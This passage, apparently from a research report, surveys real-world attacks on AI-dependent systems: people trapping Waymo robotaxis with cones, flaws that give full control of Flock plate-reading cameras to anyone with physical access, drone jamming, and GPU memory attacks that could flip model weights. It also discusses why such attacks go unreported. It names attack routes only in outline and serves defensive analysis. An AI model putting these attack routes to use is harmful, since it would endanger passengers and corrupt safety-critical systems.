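Later attacks were mostly ordinary vandalism. In February 2024 people smashed and burned a Waymo in San Francisco, that July a man was charged with slashing the tyres of 17 others, and in January 2025 people tore a car apart in Los Angeles (Time (2025)). In June 2025, during protests against immigration raids, people burned five Waymos in Los Angeles. Waymo told CBS News that it did not think anyone had singled out its cars, which "happened to be present" (*Waymo suspends car service in downtown Los Angeles* (2025)). Time cites a different explanation, that protesters wanted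 to block traffic.

The attacks continued in 2026. Los Angeles police arrested a man in July after a bystander filmed an attack on a Waymo in East Hollywood (MyNewsLA, *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo*, 2026). The same month, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) described an incident that left a passenger helpless and in grave danger. Attackers can easily trap a robotaxi that always stops for people and obstacles, whereas a human driver might have driven away.

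Since Waymo opened in Denver in September 2026, a man there has been trapping its cars. He stops his own car in front of a Waymo, sets out traffic cones so that it can't leave, and throws eggs at it. His motive is unclear, though Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, notes that his car is registered to a company that provides cars for drivers who work with Lyft, a competitor of Waymo. Prosecutors have not brought charges because they found no damage, but they are still collecting evidence.

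Waymo reports at least 30 incidents in Denver and about $2,000 in cleaning costs, according to Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026). Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* compares this with more than 270 million driverless miles. That total covers every city and many years, so it can't be used to calculate a rate for Denver, but it suggests that interference is a small problem for the company as a whole.

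### Researchers with number-plate cameras

Flock Safety sells cameras that read number plates, mostly to US police forces and private businesses. The cameras stand beside public roads, where anyone with a ladder may be able to reach them. *Examining the Security Posture of an Anti-Crime Ecosystem* (Gaines, 2025) reports 45 vulnerabilities in the company's cameras, gunshot detectors and AI computers, which Gaines bought second-hand. Of these vulnerabilities, 22 have numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws.

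Some of these flaws gave complete control to anyone with physical access to the camera. Privacy Guides' *Ben Jordan Exposes Severe Security Vulnerabilities in Flock Surveillance Cameras* (2025) describes how someone at the camera could connect to it and install their own software, without any glitching. NIST's *CVE-2025-59403 Detail*, one of the official records, confirms that the software behind the camera feed left administrative functions open without a login.

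Flock Safety (2025) replied that an attacker would need physical access and "intimate knowledge of internal device hardware". It promised hardware and software updates and told customers they did not need to do anything. But requiring physical access does little to protect a roadside camera, and Gaines learned about the hardware from second-hand units. *Has Flock Been Hacked?*, a page on the website Have I Been Flocked, which is critical of the company, says that Flock had not confirmed to Gaines that it had fixed any of the flaws.

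Full control of a camera would let an attacker replace its software or feed false pictures to the plate reader. Gaines demonstrated this access on devices he had bought, and there appear to be no confirmed reports of anyone using it to alter the readings of a camera in service.

Two other Flock controversies did not involve physical tampering. Reporters at 404 Media watched live video from cameras that Flock had left open to the internet, including one that zoomed in on a man on rollerblades and followed him. The campaign group EFF objects to the use of Flock's shared data against immigrants and people seeking abortions. Better physical security would not address that objection, which concerns how people with authorised access use genuine data.

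### Jamming in war

Armies regularly jam and spoof satellite positioning. In Ukraine, both sides do this to send drones off course, and they also jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. Most of these drones have a human pilot, so the interference usually defeats the navigation or the radio link without affecting an AI model.

Drone makers have responded to jamming by adding cameras and AI software that recognise the ground below or follow a target during the last part of the flight. These drones may still depend on satellites to reach the right area, so a false position could stop them getting there. Confirmed accounts of this happening to a particular drone are hard to find, because armies rarely publish their losses and a wreck may not show whether jamming, a software error or a hit brought the drone down.

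### Are the advanced attacks rare or just unrecognised?

One explanation for the lack of criminal cases is that easier methods work. A traffic cone can stop a robotaxi, whereas a lidar attack requires special equipment, a clear view and a lot of practice, and the car may still brake in time. A criminal who can already run programs on a company's GPU server may find a stolen password or an ordinary software flaw easier to exploit than weak memory cells.

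Few people outside laboratories seem to have had a reason to corrupt an AI model. The San Francisco protesters wanted publicity, and a cone shows up in photographs while an invisible laser does not. Drivers who put weights on their steering wheels wanted to stop the car's reminders to hold the wheel. People outside laboratories do use glitches when the benefit is clear, as the unlocked mining cards and modified Nintendo consoles show, so more of them would probably have tried corrupting AI models by now if it were equally rewarding.

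This reasoning works less well for a saboteur who wants to stay hidden, because a dishonest supplier or a foreign intelligence service would not publish its successes as hobbyists do.

The other explanation is that attacks happen and their victims take them for ordinary faults. Lin and colleagues found that a GPU under attack restarts and then marks itself for replacement, which can make it look like a failing card. Silent data corruption also happens by accident, so a wrong answer alone doesn't prove an attack. Sensor tampering can also look like an ordinary fault. NHTSA is examining nine crashes in which Tesla's self-driving software was slow to warn drivers that fog or other poor conditions had kept the cameras from picking out hazards, according to Newsday (2026). Nothing suggests tampering in those crashes, but software that is slow to warn about fog might also be slow to warn about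 a deliberately blinded camera.

A simple calculation shows how much the lack of reports can rule out. Suppose attackers carry out $\lambda$ attacks on average in some period, and victims recognise and report each one with probability $q$. If the attacks are independent, the chance of no reports at all is

$$e^{-\lambda q}$$

The chance of seeing no reports drops below 5% once $\lambda q$ exceeds 3. If victims recognise half of all attacks and nobody has reported one, the average number of attacks is unlikely to be more than six. If they recognise only one in a hundred, an average of 300 attacks would still leave a 5% chance of no reports. Nobody has measured $q$ for these attacks, but it is presumably high for eggs and very low for a single flipped weight.

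The explanation that attackers have cheaper methods seems stronger for roadside attacks, where a crude alternative is always available and a laser attacker has to get close to the car. For shared GPUs, it is harder to choose between the two explanations. An attack on a card with error correction normally produces many corrected errors that an operator could find, but some cloud providers leave error correction off. The Next Web gave 15 November 2026 as the release date for GPUThor's code, so it is also too early to infer much from the lack of known attacks using it.

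### What incident reports could show

Official records miss even some visible attacks. Waymo counted 30 or more incidents in Denver, but its investigator reported seven to the police. Police files would therefore undercount attacks by a man throwing eggs in the street, and they are much less likely to include a disturbance that nobody saw.

Good records could help distinguish attacks from accidents. A defective GPU should keep failing no matter who uses it, whereas errors caused by Rowhammer should appear on each card the attacker's account uses. A worn-out lidar should give bad readings everywhere, but an attacker at the roadside would affect several cars at the same place. Operators would have to record which programs were running or where the car was, and compare many incidents to find such patterns.

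Much of the necessary GPU data already exists. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing power for research, passed on NVIDIA's advice to monitor memory errors, unexpected resets and row remapping, in which a card replaces faulty memory rows with spare ones. The same notice says that GPUThor has no CVE number. This makes attacks harder to track, because the US government's catalogue of known exploited flaws lists only those with CVE numbers.

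For cars, the most useful evidence of tampering is the raw sensor data from the seconds before a crash. A lidar removal attack leaves scattered points where a solid object should be, and radio interference can leave stripes in a camera's pictures. A report that records only the software's failure to detect a pedestrian loses this information. Evidence of a chip fault is even easier to lose, since a technician who resets a stalled robot before copying its memory may erase the only trace.

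US crash reporting has wider problems than this. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office (2026) wrote to NHTSA about "dangerous gaps" in its data on automated driving, after a Reuters investigation into Tesla's safety statistics. The complaint was about the cars' safety, not tampering, but investigators would need much of the same data for both. UN Regulation 155 doesn't require carmakers to publish their reports to the approval authority, so outsiders can't tell whether those reports mention sensor attacks or whether anyone looked for them.
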